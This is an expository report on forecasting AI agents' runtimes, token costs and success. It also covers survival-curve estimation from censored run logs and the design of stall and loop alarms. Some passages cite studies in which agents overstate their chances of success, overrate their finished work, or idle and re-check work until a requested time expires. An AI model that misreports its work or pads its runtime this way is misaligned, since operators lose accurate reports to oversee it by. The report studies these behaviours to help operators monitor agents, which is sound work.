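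Only six of Garikaparthi's tests involved an agent with tools. GPT-5 took about a minute on each and overestimated its runtime by a factor of 6 to 26. GPT-4o's forecasts for four of the tasks were closer, at 0.4 to 2.0 times the runtime, but those runs all lasted between 609 and 616 seconds and apparently failed. Such similar lengths suggest that a time limit ended the runs, in which case nobody knows how long they would have taken.

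### Working for a set time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked agents to work on each task for a stated time, such as 5, 20 or 80 minutes. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Fable 5.1 in 4%. Astra was typically off by a factor of 1.18, compared with 2.9 when it forecast its own runtime.

To forecast how long a run will take, an agent has to estimate how much work the task needs and how fast it will do that work. To run for a requested time, it only has to check a clock as it works and stop or continue accordingly. Fable 5.1 was the best of the three at forecasting and the worst at running for the requested time. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Fable ran 1.9 times as long and Astra ran 12.1 times as long. Most of the difference between the models remained when the experimenters swapped the two harnesses.

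An operator who needs a result by five o'clock might therefore do better to ask Astra to work until five than to ask it for a forecast. However, on 64% of tasks Astra got the same score when asked to work for the longest time as when asked to work for the shortest. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs with usable transcripts, the agent sat idle until the time was up, and in 74 it spent the end of the run re-checking earlier work.

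### Estimates made after a run

An agent can easily state how long a finished run took if the transcript contains times. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the three agents how long their own finished runs of 23 tasks had taken. With the session intact, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. Taking away the tools changed little. When the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues from the transcript, Sol's error rose to a factor of 5.4 and the other two agents' to about 2.6. Much of this error came from short exam questions, and without them the errors were between 1.4 and 2.0.

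Garikaparthi's models had no timestamps and estimated durations about as badly. GPT-4o estimated an average of 42 seconds for replies that took 8 seconds, and "30 seconds" for agent runs that took ten minutes. An operator whose log lacks start and end times can't recover them by asking the agent, unless the transcript contains them.

### Forecasts in tokens

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to forecast their token use instead of their runtime. They used eight models in one harness on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports with the code they refer to. The forecasting agent could read the code and run the existing tests, but the researchers told it to estimate the tokens for each stage of the work and not to fix anything. Each model made three forecasts per task.

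The highest correlation between forecast and actual tokens was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which means the forecasts explained about 15% of the variation. Input tokens, which account for most of the cost, were harder to forecast for every model except Kimi K2. All eight models underestimated both input and output tokens. Their input forecasts also stayed in a narrow range, even when actual use reached millions of tokens.

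Forecasting cost more than twice as much as running the task for Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, about a third as much for Sonnet 4.5, and less than 6% as much for GPT-5.2. Bai and colleagues suggest using self-forecasts as a rough warning of expensive tasks. A correlation of 0.39 is high enough for that purpose but too low for quoting prices to customers. *TokenCast* adapts the same prompt to compare self-forecasts with forecasts from models trained on logs.

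### Forecasts during a run

A forecast can improve once a run has begun. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded complete runs by five models, then replayed each run one turn at a time to the model that produced it. After each turn, the model saw the history and the resources used so far. It then had to give a range for what the rest of the run would use, or answer that success within the budget was impossible. Replaying a recording keeps the tokens used for forecasting out of the total being forecast.

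The four settings were bug fixing, a box-pushing puzzle, question answering with a search tool, and a simulated manufacturer with limits on money, storage and simulated weeks. In bug fixing, the range contained the true remainder 44% of the time for GPT-5.2 Instant, the best model, and 6.5% for Qwen3-235B, the worst. The best result in any setting was 50%. The models did not state a probability for their ranges, so 44% does not by itself show poor calibration. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, more of the misses were underestimates than overestimates, whereas ranges that were merely too narrow would have missed about equally often in each direction.

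Seeing more of a run didn't reliably improve the estimates. On the puzzle, Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better over all turns than on the first turn alone at judging whether a run could succeed, while Qwen got worse on bug fixing. In the simulation, Lin and colleagues compared the models with a simple formula that extends the average use per turn so far to the end of the run. The models were usually closer on storage, but the formula often did as well on spending. The formula had the advantage that every simulated run lasted exactly 12 turns, which an operator couldn't count on.

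The models were also slow to recognize failure. In runs that would fail, they still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used. Stopping each run the first time the model judged success impossible would still have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but it would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Those savings don't subtract the tokens used to ask the model for a judgment after every turn.

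### Too many minutes, too few tokens

Agents seem to overestimate their time and underestimate their tokens. An agent can make both errors even when it correctly predicts the steps, because time and tokens grow differently. Suppose it correctly expects 20 steps that each add 1,000 tokens. If it counts each token once, it will forecast 20,000 tokens, about a tenth of the real total of 210,000, which includes re-reading, as in the earlier example. If it also assumes a minute per step, as a person might need, it will forecast 20 minutes. At ten seconds a step, the run takes little more than three minutes, so the time forecast is six times too high.

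There are other differences between the experiments, but none of them settles the matter:

- **Model generation.** Bai and colleagues tested models that were mostly a year or so older than Fable 5.1 and Astra. But GPT-5 overestimated its time in Garikaparthi's test and underestimated its tokens in theirs, so age can't be the whole explanation.
- **Prompts.** The token prompt included a worked example with a total of about 1.27 million tokens, which might have pulled the forecasts toward that figure. Only two models would still follow the instructions without the example, and their underestimates got worse. In the time experiments, swapping "complete" for "finish" moved forecasts by about 10%, far too little to matter here.
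- **Access to the environment.** The token forecasters could explore the code, whereas the main time forecasts came from a one-line question. In a preliminary test, though, giving Sol documentation and a working environment made its time forecasts longer still.

Re-reading doesn't fully explain the token underestimates either, because agents also underestimated their output tokens, which don't include re-read text. Lin and colleagues counted only the fresh tokens in each turn, which also leaves out re-reading, and still found underestimates. An agent that underestimates how much it will write should, if anything, also underestimate how long it will take. Agents may overestimate their time because they assume they write far more slowly than they do, but nobody has shown this. They weren't simply repeating human times, at least in the case of Fable 5 and Sol, which estimated that a skilled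 human would take three to four times as long as they would. None of these experiments asked the same agent to estimate both minutes and tokens for the same runs, which would be the obvious way to test whether agents misjudge their writing speed.

### Forecasts of success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their probability of success before, during and after a run. Some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded 22% of the time. If such an agent answered 77% for every run, its Brier score would be 0.47. Predicting the log's 22% success rate for every run would score 0.17.

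Forecasts made before the run tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work did, though the difference was not always statistically reliable. Asking the agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's preliminary work on rebuilding programs, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their finished work by an average of 20 points out of 100, while Opus 5 usually underrated its own by more than 10. Because the bias varies between agents, an operator would have to measure it separately for each one.

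### Experts' ratings of difficulty

SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long each task would take a professional developer. Bai and colleagues compared these estimates with the number of tokens that agents used. The Kendall correlation, which measures how well two orderings agree, was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. Of the tasks rated under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour, and 11.1% of the tasks rated over an hour used fewer than the average task rated under 15 minutes.

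Bai and colleagues call the ratings a weak predictor. That is fair for predicting the token use of a single task, but the ratings separated the quickest tasks from the longest fairly well with only three levels. They may have done better than the agents' own forecasts. On bell-shaped data, the ratings' Kendall correlation of 0.32 would correspond to an ordinary correlation of about 0.48, compared with the agents' best of 0.39. This comparison is rough because token counts are not bell-shaped and the ratings contain many ties. The experts were also estimating a person's time, not an agent's tokens.

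Human ratings of task length also gave some indication of how many steps agents would take on computer-use tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long jobs in desktop software, sorts its tasks by estimated human time. Agents averaged 150 steps or fewer on 20.8% of the tasks rated under half an hour and on none of those rated over two hours. But 44.4% of the tasks that were easy for people were hard for agents, which the benchmark's designers attribute to the demands of reading and operating a screen.

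### Operators' own forecasts

No published study appears to have asked operators to forecast how long autonomous agent runs would take, or whether they would fail, and then scored the forecasts. The closest experiments involved people using AI assistance on short tasks. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), people expected the assistance to speed up 18 of 24 tasks. The assistance saved about 26 seconds on the difficult versions and made no measurable difference on the easy ones. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), a related paper, reports on 1,001 people who did such tasks either alone or with a GPT-4o chat window. The person was working the whole time, so the recorded times don't show how long an agent would take on its own.

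Studies of people supervising agents are closer to the operator's situation, but they didn't collect forecasts of the agents' runs. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) had participants estimate how long a task would take them to do alone. Those estimates had almost no relation to how long they then spent reviewing the agent's work (a correlation of -0.17). *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) asked 16 people what waiting for an agent was like, including whether their attention drifted, but not how long they expected to wait.

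It is therefore unknown whether an experienced operator can beat the agents' typical error of 2.6 to 3.8, or beat the history median. Testing this would take little effort, since the operator only has to write down a time and a probability of failure before each run. The operator, the agent and the formula should all have the same log, which the agents in these experiments lacked. In the closest test, which was small, Garikaparthi told GPT-5 how far off one earlier forecast had been. Its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times to 2.3 times, but on different tasks, so the feedback may not explain the whole improvement.

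## How much repeated runs of the same task differ

Runs of the same task differ even when the task and the agent stay the same, and these differences limit how accurately a single run can be forecast. An operator whose log has several runs of each task can measure the differences before fitting any model.

### Spread between runs of one task

Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on every coding task in their study of token use. For a given model and task, the highest token count among the four runs was about twice the lowest, on average. The largest difference between two runs of one task was about 30-fold.

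Both figures can be true because the first is an average and the second is the most extreme case. If 99 model-task pairs had a ratio of 1.7 and one had a ratio of 30, the average would still be about 2. The twofold ratio is for a single model, but the 30-fold gap describes runs of one task and may also include a difference between models.

The ratio also depends on the number of runs, because each extra run could be an extreme one. If token counts follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an average ratio of 2 among four runs would become about 2.7 among ten. On the same assumption, a forecaster who knew every task's median would typically be off by a factor of about 1.3. Agents that forecast their own runtimes were off by a factor of 2.6 or more. The comparison is loose, because it sets tokens against minutes, but it suggests that chance accounts for only a small part of the agents' error.

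Newer models still vary a good deal from run to run. *TokenCast*, whose tests included GPT-5.4, reports that token use can differ more than tenfold between runs of the same task.

Outcomes also vary between runs, and in the five sets of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analyzed, 22% to 41% of model-task pairs had both a success and a failure. This share rises with the number of attempts. An agent that succeeds with probability q has a 1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r chance of producing both outcomes in r attempts. If q is 0.8, that is 32% for two attempts and 89% for ten. In the two sets with ten attempts at every task, only 35% and 41% of pairs had both outcomes, so on most tasks the agent must have had a strong tendency to succeed or to fail. A few earlier runs are enough to forecast the outcome of those tasks.

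### What the extra tokens buy

Bai and colleagues also ranked the four runs of each task by cost. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then stopped rising. When they ranked the runs by output tokens alone, accuracy fell back in the runs that produced the most tokens.

In the more expensive runs, agents viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. Some repetition is unavoidable, since a longer run has more chances to open a file twice and an agent may have good reason to return to a file when fixing a difficult bug. But in models with high token use, such as Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4, about half of all file views and edits were repeats, even on tasks that every model solved.

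### Long right tails

A run can't take less than no time, but it can take almost any amount of extra time. Runtimes therefore tend to have a long right tail, meaning that most runs are fairly short and a few are very long. Suppose ten runs of a task took 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7, 9, 12, 25 and 70 minutes:

| Figure | Minutes | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 7 | What a typical run takes |
| Mean | 15 | Budget for many runs |
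| 90th percentile | 25 | Deadline for one run |

Eight of the ten runs were shorter than the mean, so the mean describes a typical run poorly. It is still the right figure for a budget or for the total time of a queue. For a deadline, the operator needs a time that most runs will meet, and nine of these ten finished within 25 minutes.

A deadline that several runs must all meet has to be set at a higher percentile of run time than a deadline for one run. If each run has a 90% chance of finishing within 25 minutes, the chance that ten independent runs started together all do so is 0.9^10, or about 35%. To raise that chance to 90%, the operator has to set the deadline at about the 99th percentile, which they can't estimate from ten past runs.

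Times and costs in logs of real work also have a long right tail. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex for their daily work. The median time to complete a request was 38 seconds, the mean was 4.3 minutes, the 90th percentile was 6.4 minutes and the 99th was 43.9 minutes. The median cost of a session was $0.61 and the mean was $9.70. These figures cover many different tasks, so the tail is probably longer than it would be for repeats of one task.

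A few slow tool calls account for much of the tail. In *TraceLab*, 4% of tool calls took more than a minute, and these accounted for 85% of all tool-call time. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe one bug-fixing run in which installing a software package took 171 times as long as the quickest command.

Runtime also varies for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices. Chang and colleagues ran eight copies of one installation task at once. The copies took an average of 54 seconds when each had its own processors and 66 seconds when all eight shared the same pool. In another test, a model took 1.8 times as long to produce each token when its server was also handling two very long requests. Two runs with identical steps and tokens can therefore have quite different runtimes, and forecasts based on runs logged under light load may underestimate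 runtimes under heavy load.

### Whether failed runs are longer

Early studies found that agents take longer when they fail. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025), failed runs of RepairAgent, a bug-fixing agent, averaged 40 iterations and successful ones 22. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that failed runs were between 12.6% and 82.5% longer, depending on the agent and the benchmark. These gaps may partly reflect task difficulty, since agents fail more often on hard tasks, which take longer anyway.

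Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, separated the two effects using 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 coding tasks, measuring length in steps. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when they compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, failed runs were shorter, averaging 39.6 steps against 44.0 for successful runs. Successful runs were longer on 63% of those tasks.

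A made-up example with two agents and three tasks shows how this can happen:

| Task | Thorough agent | Hasty agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Success, 30 steps | Success, 20 steps |
| Medium | Success, 40 steps | Failure, 30 steps |
| Hard | Failure, 60 steps | Failure, 50 steps |

Both agents' failed runs are longer on average than their successful ones. The thorough agent averages 60 steps when it fails and 35 when it succeeds, and the hasty agent averages 40 and 20. But on the medium task, the only one where the agents' outcomes differed, the success took 40 steps and the failure 30. Harder tasks take both agents more steps, and the thorough agent, which succeeds more often, takes more steps than the hasty one on every task.

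The operator, however, wants to know whether longer runs by the same agent on the same task are more likely to fail. Mehtiyev and Assunção couldn't test this because they had only one run per agent and task. The closest evidence comes from Bai and colleagues, who ranked runs of the same model on the same task by cost and found that accuracy hardly changed after the second-cheapest run. An alarm triggered whenever a run exceeds the agent's average length would therefore mostly pick out hard tasks.

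Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest watching what an agent does in its first ten steps instead. Agents that read more code before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents), as did agents that spent a larger share of their steps on testing (0.50). But each agent behaved similarly on simple and complex tasks, so a monitor that flags early editing would flag nearly all of one agent's runs and hardly any of another's. It might help an operator choose an agent, but it probably wouldn't help them decide which of that agent's runs to stop.

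In their results, agents with the same model in different harnesses had the same outcome on 71% to 93% of tasks, compared with 47% to 88% for agents with the same harness and different models. Some of the models compared were very unequal, which lowers the second range. Still, an operator with too few past runs would probably do better to use outcomes from the same model in another harness than from a different model in the same harness.

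### Logs of deployed agents

Benchmark runs go from start to finish without anyone intervening. In ordinary use, a person types a message, the agent works until it stops, and the person replies. The closest equivalent to a benchmark run is one such turn, which *TraceLab* calls a request.

Most turns are short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a median of about 45 seconds for turns in Claude Code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers, reports a median of about 20 seconds for Claude Code. Only about one turn in a thousand lasted 45 minutes or more in both data sets, but about one request in a hundred took 44 minutes or more in *TraceLab*. Zhu and colleagues recorded their own research group's work for *TraceLab*, so the requests may have been unusually demanding.

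Users interrupted 4.5% of turns in *SWE-chat*. Anthropic found that new users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to go on alone. An interruption is therefore a poor label for failure. Interruptions also distort the runtimes, because users who interrupt slow turns keep some of the longest runtimes out of the log.

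None of these logs has a tested outcome for each turn. *TraceLab* has timestamps, token counts and tool calls, but no field for whether the work was correct. Zhu and colleagues removed the text of messages and tool results from the public version to protect privacy, so other researchers can't add that label. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate each session from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored 50 or more. They read the 50 lowest-rated sessions and found that one of the most common problems was the user interrupting before the agent could deliver anything, so the rating counts these censored runs as failures.

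Sessions that users abandoned may be missing. The average rating was 73.2, and Baumann and colleagues calculate that it would fall to 58.6 if 20% of all sessions had been abandoned and scored zero. Users objected to the agent's work after about 46% of prompts, by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting that something had failed. Ratings may still be high because a session can end well after several corrections.

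Silence is also harder to interpret in these logs. Chang and colleagues studied 35,037 sessions from one day of a commercial coding agent's traffic. In the median session, the model and its tools were working only 20% of the time. The agent often paused to wait for an approval, a reply or a subagent's result. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, and some lasted overnight. A stall detector that relies on silence alone would therefore raise frequent false alarms. Chang and colleagues recommend that harnesses record "waiting" as a separate state from running and finished.

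### How use in the field differs from benchmarks

A benchmark task comes with complete instructions and a test, but people often start with a vague request and add to it as they see results. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) measured the effect by giving agents the same coding tasks through a simulated user, who revealed the requirements gradually and asked for revisions. The strongest models' success rates fell by roughly half, and the runs needed many more exchanges and tokens. Benchmark success rates and costs are therefore likely to be too optimistic for work that starts with a vague request.

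Requests in real use also come in the middle of long sessions. In *TraceLab*, Codex produced about 43 tokens per second when the conversation so far was around 12,000 to 23,000 tokens long, and about 29 when it was near 185,000. So the same request will probably take longer late in a session than at the start.

The biggest difference may be who picks the tasks. Benchmark designers pick tasks that a program can check and that not every agent solves, while users pick whatever they think is worth handing over. In *SWE-chat*, only 12% of prompts asked for new code. The most common specific purpose of a prompt was to understand existing code (18%), and it is hard to test automatically whether an explanation is good.

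The tasks people delegate also change over time. The 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly across model releases, and Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks were part of the cause. After mid-January the longest turns shortened somewhat. The number of users had doubled by mid-February, and people may have returned from holiday projects to narrower work tasks.

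Shifts like these can make a log misleading even when every entry is accurate. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of small tasks and 40% of large ones, and 80 of every 100 tasks are small. Its overall success rate is 80%. A better version succeeds on 95% and 60%, so people give it more large tasks, until half of its tasks are large. The overall rate falls to 77.5%, although the agent has improved on both kinds of task. Conversely, if an operator has so far delegated only small tasks, the log will show a high success rate but contain no results for large ones.

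## Estimating finishing, failing and stalling times from incomplete logs

A run is censored if a person or a limit stopped it, or if it is still going. Its log gives only a minimum for how long the run would have taken. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who leave a trial or are still alive when it ends, and their methods also work on agent logs.

### Why averaging the finished runs misleads

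Suppose an agent has made ten runs of similar tasks with a 40-minute limit. Five succeeded, after 4, 6, 9, 15 and 30 minutes. Two failed, after 5 and 12 minutes. One is still running at 20 minutes, and the limit stopped the other two.

Using only the runs that ended by themselves overstates the success rate and understates the average time to success. Five of those seven runs succeeded (71%), in an average of 12.8 minutes. But of all ten runs, two failed and two others had not succeeded by 40 minutes, so the true share of successes by then must be either 50% or 60%, depending on the run that is still going. Short runs finish first, which makes the average too low, and the average also depends on when the operator checks. If all ten runs had started together, an operator checking after 10 minutes would have found three successes with an average of 6.3 minutes.

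### The survival curve and the hazard

The survival curve, S(t), is the share of runs still going after t minutes. The hazard, or the chance that a run still going ends in the next moment, is d/n in a log, where n is the number of runs still going just before a given minute and d is the number that end then. (Researchers also calculate a hazard over task length instead of clock time.)

Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard way of estimating the curve in 1958. It multiplies together the shares of runs that get past each ending time up to t:

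S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ)

In the example, 9 of 10 runs get past minute 4 and 8 of the remaining 9 get past minute 5, so S(5) is 9/10 × 8/9, or 80%. A censored run counts in n only until its log stops, so nobody has to guess when the run will end. The run last seen at 20 minutes counts at minute 15 but not at minute 30.

### Success and failure as separate endings

The survival curve shows when runs end but not whether they succeeded or failed. Successes and failures need separate curves because their timing can differ. For example, *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* describes logs from coding agents in which some failures came fairly quickly and others took many steps.

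The Aalen-Johansen estimator extends Kaplan-Meier to several endings. Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004), in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, explain it in two steps. The analyst calculates the survival curve with every kind of ending counted. Then, at each ending time, the analyst multiplies the share of runs still going just before by the hazard of one kind of ending, and adds up the results:

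Success by t = sum of S(just before tⱼ) × (successes at tⱼ / nⱼ), over all ending times up to t

The same sum with failures in place of successes gives the failure curve. For the ten runs, the calculation goes like this:

| Minute | Still going just before | Event | Still going after | Succeeded by then | Failed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | Success | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 9 | Failure | 80% | 10% | 10% |
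| 6 | 8 | Success | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 9 | 7 | Success | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 12 | 6 | Failure | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 15 | 5 | Success | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 20 | 4 | Last sight of one run | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 30 | 3 | Success | 27% | 53% | 20% |
| 40 | 2 | Limit stops both | 27% | 53% | 20% |

Each run has a weight of 10% until minute 20. When one run drops out, its 10% is split equally among the three that remain, raising each of their weights to 13.3%. The success at minute 30 therefore brings the total for successes to 53%. By 40 minutes, 20% have failed and 27% are unresolved.

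A common mistake is to estimate the success rate with Kaplan-Meier by treating each failure as a censored run. This assumes that a failed run would have succeeded later if somebody had kept watching. In the example, it gives 64% success. Treating successes as censored in the same way gives 26% failure, and adding the 27% unresolved brings the total to 117%.

To measure how much this matters in practice, Stegherr, Schmoor and colleagues (2020), in *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)*, estimated the risk of 186 types of side effect in 17 clinical trials, where a patient who dies or stops treatment can no longer have the side effect recorded. On average, the mistaken method gave risks 1.21 times as high as the Aalen-Johansen estimates. The share of all patients with the side effect was only about 3% too low, because few patients in these trials were censored.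 An operator whose log has hardly any unresolved runs can probably estimate the success rate by dividing the number of successes by the number of all runs.

Leaving out the failed runs isn't a solution either. *How to handle mortality when investigating length of hospital stay* (Brock, Barnes and colleagues, 2011) discusses researchers who estimated how soon pneumonia patients go home by excluding those who died. The result applies only to patients who will survive, and nobody knows who they are on the day of admission. Dropping the two failures from the ten runs gives a 67% chance of success by 40 minutes, but that figure applies only to runs that won't fail, which can't be identified in advance either.

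### Forecasts for a run that is still going

The same table gives forecasts for a run in progress. For a run still going at minute s, the chance of success by minute t is

(success by t − success by s) / S(s)

Just after minute 15, 40% of runs have succeeded and 40% are still going. Another 13.3% of all runs succeed by minute 40, so a run that is still going has a 13.3/40, or 33%, chance of succeeding by then. At the start, its chance was 53%.

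The area under the survival curve gives the expected time. Over the first 40 minutes, this is 19.8 minutes for a new run. A run still going just after minute 15 is expected to use 21.7 of the remaining 25 minutes, so it has longer to go, on average, than a new run. This is typical of runtimes with a long tail.

Ten runs are far too few for a precise forecast. Using the standard error formula for a survival curve, given by Brock and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for the 27% unresolved is 0% to 56%. The 33% is even less certain because it rests on one success among the three runs observed past minute 20, and the exact 95% interval for one success in three is about 1% to 91%.

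### When the estimates break down

Both estimators require that runs censored at a given time, such as minute 20, have the same prospects as the runs that stay in the log. This holds when a fixed time limit ends the runs, but not when an operator stops the ones that look bad.

Suppose that 60 of 100 runs have succeeded after 10 minutes. The operator looks at the other 40, sees that half are hopeless and stops them. Of the 20 left, 16 succeed by minute 40. If the log records the stopped runs as censored, the success rate is estimated as if they would have succeeded as often as the runs that continued, which gives 92% when the true rate is 76%.

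The simplest remedy is to record a stop for cause as a separate outcome. Stegherr and colleagues did this with patients who left treatment for reasons possibly related to their illness or the drug. In the example, the estimates become 76% succeeded, 20% stopped and 4% unresolved. The 76% is the agent's success rate under this operator's supervision. If some of the stopped runs would have recovered, the agent would succeed more often if left alone.

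Another remedy is to give more weight to runs that continued when similar runs were stopped. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* recommends this kind of reweighting when patients who respond badly to a drug tend to move to another hospital. If an operator stopped half of the runs that showed three errors in a row, each similar run that continued would count twice. This works only if the log contains whatever the operator reacted to and some runs with that sign were allowed to continue. An operator could ensure the second condition by letting a few randomly chosen suspicious runs continue.

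An operator can't tell from the log whether the assumption holds. *Relaxing the independent censoring assumption in the Cox proportional hazards model* points out that the error can be in either direction, since some patients leave a study because they are getting worse and others because they have recovered. Users of coding agents also sometimes interrupt a run because they already have what they need. The operator can at least calculate the two extremes, first by assuming that every run with an unknown outcome failed and then by assuming that every one succeeded. In the ten-run log, these are 50% and 60%.

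Changes over time cause a similar problem, which *Trial emulation and survival analysis for disease incidence registers* describes for kidney transplants. Recent patients do better because treatment has improved, but they haven't been in the register for long, so the later part of the survival curve comes mostly from patients treated years ago. In an agent log, if a new version's runs are all unfinished, the estimates for long runtimes describe the old version.

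Changing the time limit can also bias the curve. If an operator raised the limit from 40 to 120 minutes last week, only runs since then contribute to the curve beyond minute 40. This is harmless if nothing else changed, but people usually raise a limit because they have started giving agents bigger tasks. It is safer to estimate separate curves for each limit and each agent version, or to use the combined log only up to the old limit.

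### Survival curves for agents in a waiting game

Researchers have begun to apply these estimators to agents. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which psychologists see how long a child can resist one sweet in order to get two. At each of up to 20 steps, an agent had to say whether it would wait or eat the marshmallow, and eating it ended the run. The experiment covered 84,540 runs by eight models, most of them small or old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The prompts varied the agent's supposed age and craving, whether it saw other agents' choices, and whether it had to question itself before answering.

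About 6% of agents ate the marshmallow at the first step, and about 17% ate it at some point. The hazard was around ten times as high at the first step as it was on average afterwards. Two models had a low, nearly flat hazard throughout, some ate the marshmallow mostly at the start, and others had a second peak late in the run. A single success rate would hide these differences, which matter for deciding when to check on a run.

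Bogdanov and colleagues also used a logistic regression to estimate how each part of the prompt changed the hazard. The model is log(h / (1 − h)) = αₜ + Xβ, where h is the hazard at a step, αₜ is a baseline for that step and X describes the prompt. Telling the agent it was a child rather than an adult multiplied the odds of eating by 8.65, so at a step where the adult's risk was 0.5%, the child's would be 4.2%. Seeing other agents' choices made no measurable difference. An operator could fit the same kind of model to an ordinary log, using task type and agent version instead of personas.

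The experiment is a weak test of how well the estimators cope with missing data. Every censored run was censored at step 20, so the Kaplan-Meier curve is identical to the plain share of agents still waiting. Runs could also end early in only one way, so the researchers did not need Aalen-Johansen.

### Setting a stall alarm

Time since the last sign of progress is a better trigger for a stall alarm than total runtime, because long runs are not necessarily unproductive. According to *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026), runs with longer contexts wasted a larger, smaller or similar share of their output, depending on the benchmark. The sign of progress might be a completed tool call, a changed file or a newly passing test.

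To choose the threshold, the operator collects the gaps between such signs in past runs and picks a length that very few of them exceed. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, a healthy run with 100 gaps has a 63% chance of setting off at least one false alarm, assuming the gaps are independent. At the 99.9th percentile, the chance is about 10%. Estimating such a high percentile takes thousands of gaps, but fifty runs with 100 gaps each provide 5,000.

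Different actions need different thresholds. If 4% of tool calls take more than a minute, as in Zhu and colleagues' log, a one-minute alarm would go off about twice in a run with 50 tool calls. Installations and test suites should each have their own threshold. Some agents also pause on purpose. In *OSWorld 2.0*, 13.9% of the actions by agents using desktop software were waits. The alarm's clock should stop while an agent waits for a person's approval.

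Gaps can also be censored. If the operator kills every run that has been silent for ten minutes, the log will never contain a longer completed gap. Leaving out the gaps cut short by a kill makes the threshold too low. Kaplan-Meier corrects this if the analyst treats the end of a gap as the event and the kill as censoring.

If stalls are rare, even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs stall and a detector flags all of them, but also flags 10% of the healthy runs. That makes 20 true alarms and 98 false ones, so only 17% of alarms are real. An alarm should therefore prompt a closer look at the run rather than an automatic kill.

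### Slow tool calls, loops and dead processes

What to look for depends on the cause of the silence, or of the useless activity:

| Cause | Process responds | Steps completed | Work advances | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow tool call | Usually | None while the call is open | Not known yet | Wait for the usual time of that kind of call |
| Loop | Yes | Yes | No | Prompt a new approach, or stop the run |
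| Dead process | No | None | No | Restart, from saved work if there is any |

Many systems rely on a heartbeat, a signal that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a draft standard, notes that the heartbeat may come from a separate part of the program and continue while the main loop is blocked. The draft therefore adds a counter that goes up with every completed model call, tool call or message. If the agent should be working and the counter hasn't moved for a set time, the server marks the run as stalled until the counter goes up again. The time limit can differ between agents, since producing an image can take far longer than producing text.

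For a slow tool call, the operator can compare how long its entry in the trace log has been open with how long past calls of the same kind took. Some hosting platforms may shut down an agent during such a call. *Cloudflare's long running agents* puts the limit at about 70 to 140 seconds of inactivity, unless the developer turns on a heartbeat that resets the timer. The heartbeat keeps the process alive even if the call never returns.

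*Agent Team Work Zone* (2026), a framework for teams of Claude Code agents, has the lead agent check whether another agent is still running by sending it a new message. If the agent doesn't reply, the framework treats it as dead. An "active" entry in a status file or a reply from several turns ago doesn't count as evidence that the agent is running. This check avoids waiting for an agent that no longer exists, but an agent in the middle of a long call might not reply either, and replacing it could leave two agents editing the same files.

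Loops are harder to catch because a looping agent keeps completing calls, so the progress counter keeps rising. The usual method is to check for repeated calls. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the harness sends a reminder after five identical tool calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failing ones. Any change in the arguments resets the count, which avoids flagging an agent that is reading a long file page by page but also misses a looping agent that makes a trivial change each time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests also measuring how similar consecutive actions are and tracking a result such as the number of passing tests.

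Repeated calls are common in at least some models. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model made the same call at least three turns in a row in 12.4% of its samples, and another did so in 28.9%. Three is a low threshold, so these figures may include repetition that was necessary. In the paper's example, an agent typed "HEAD NORTH" three times, which may have been how it had to move three steps north.

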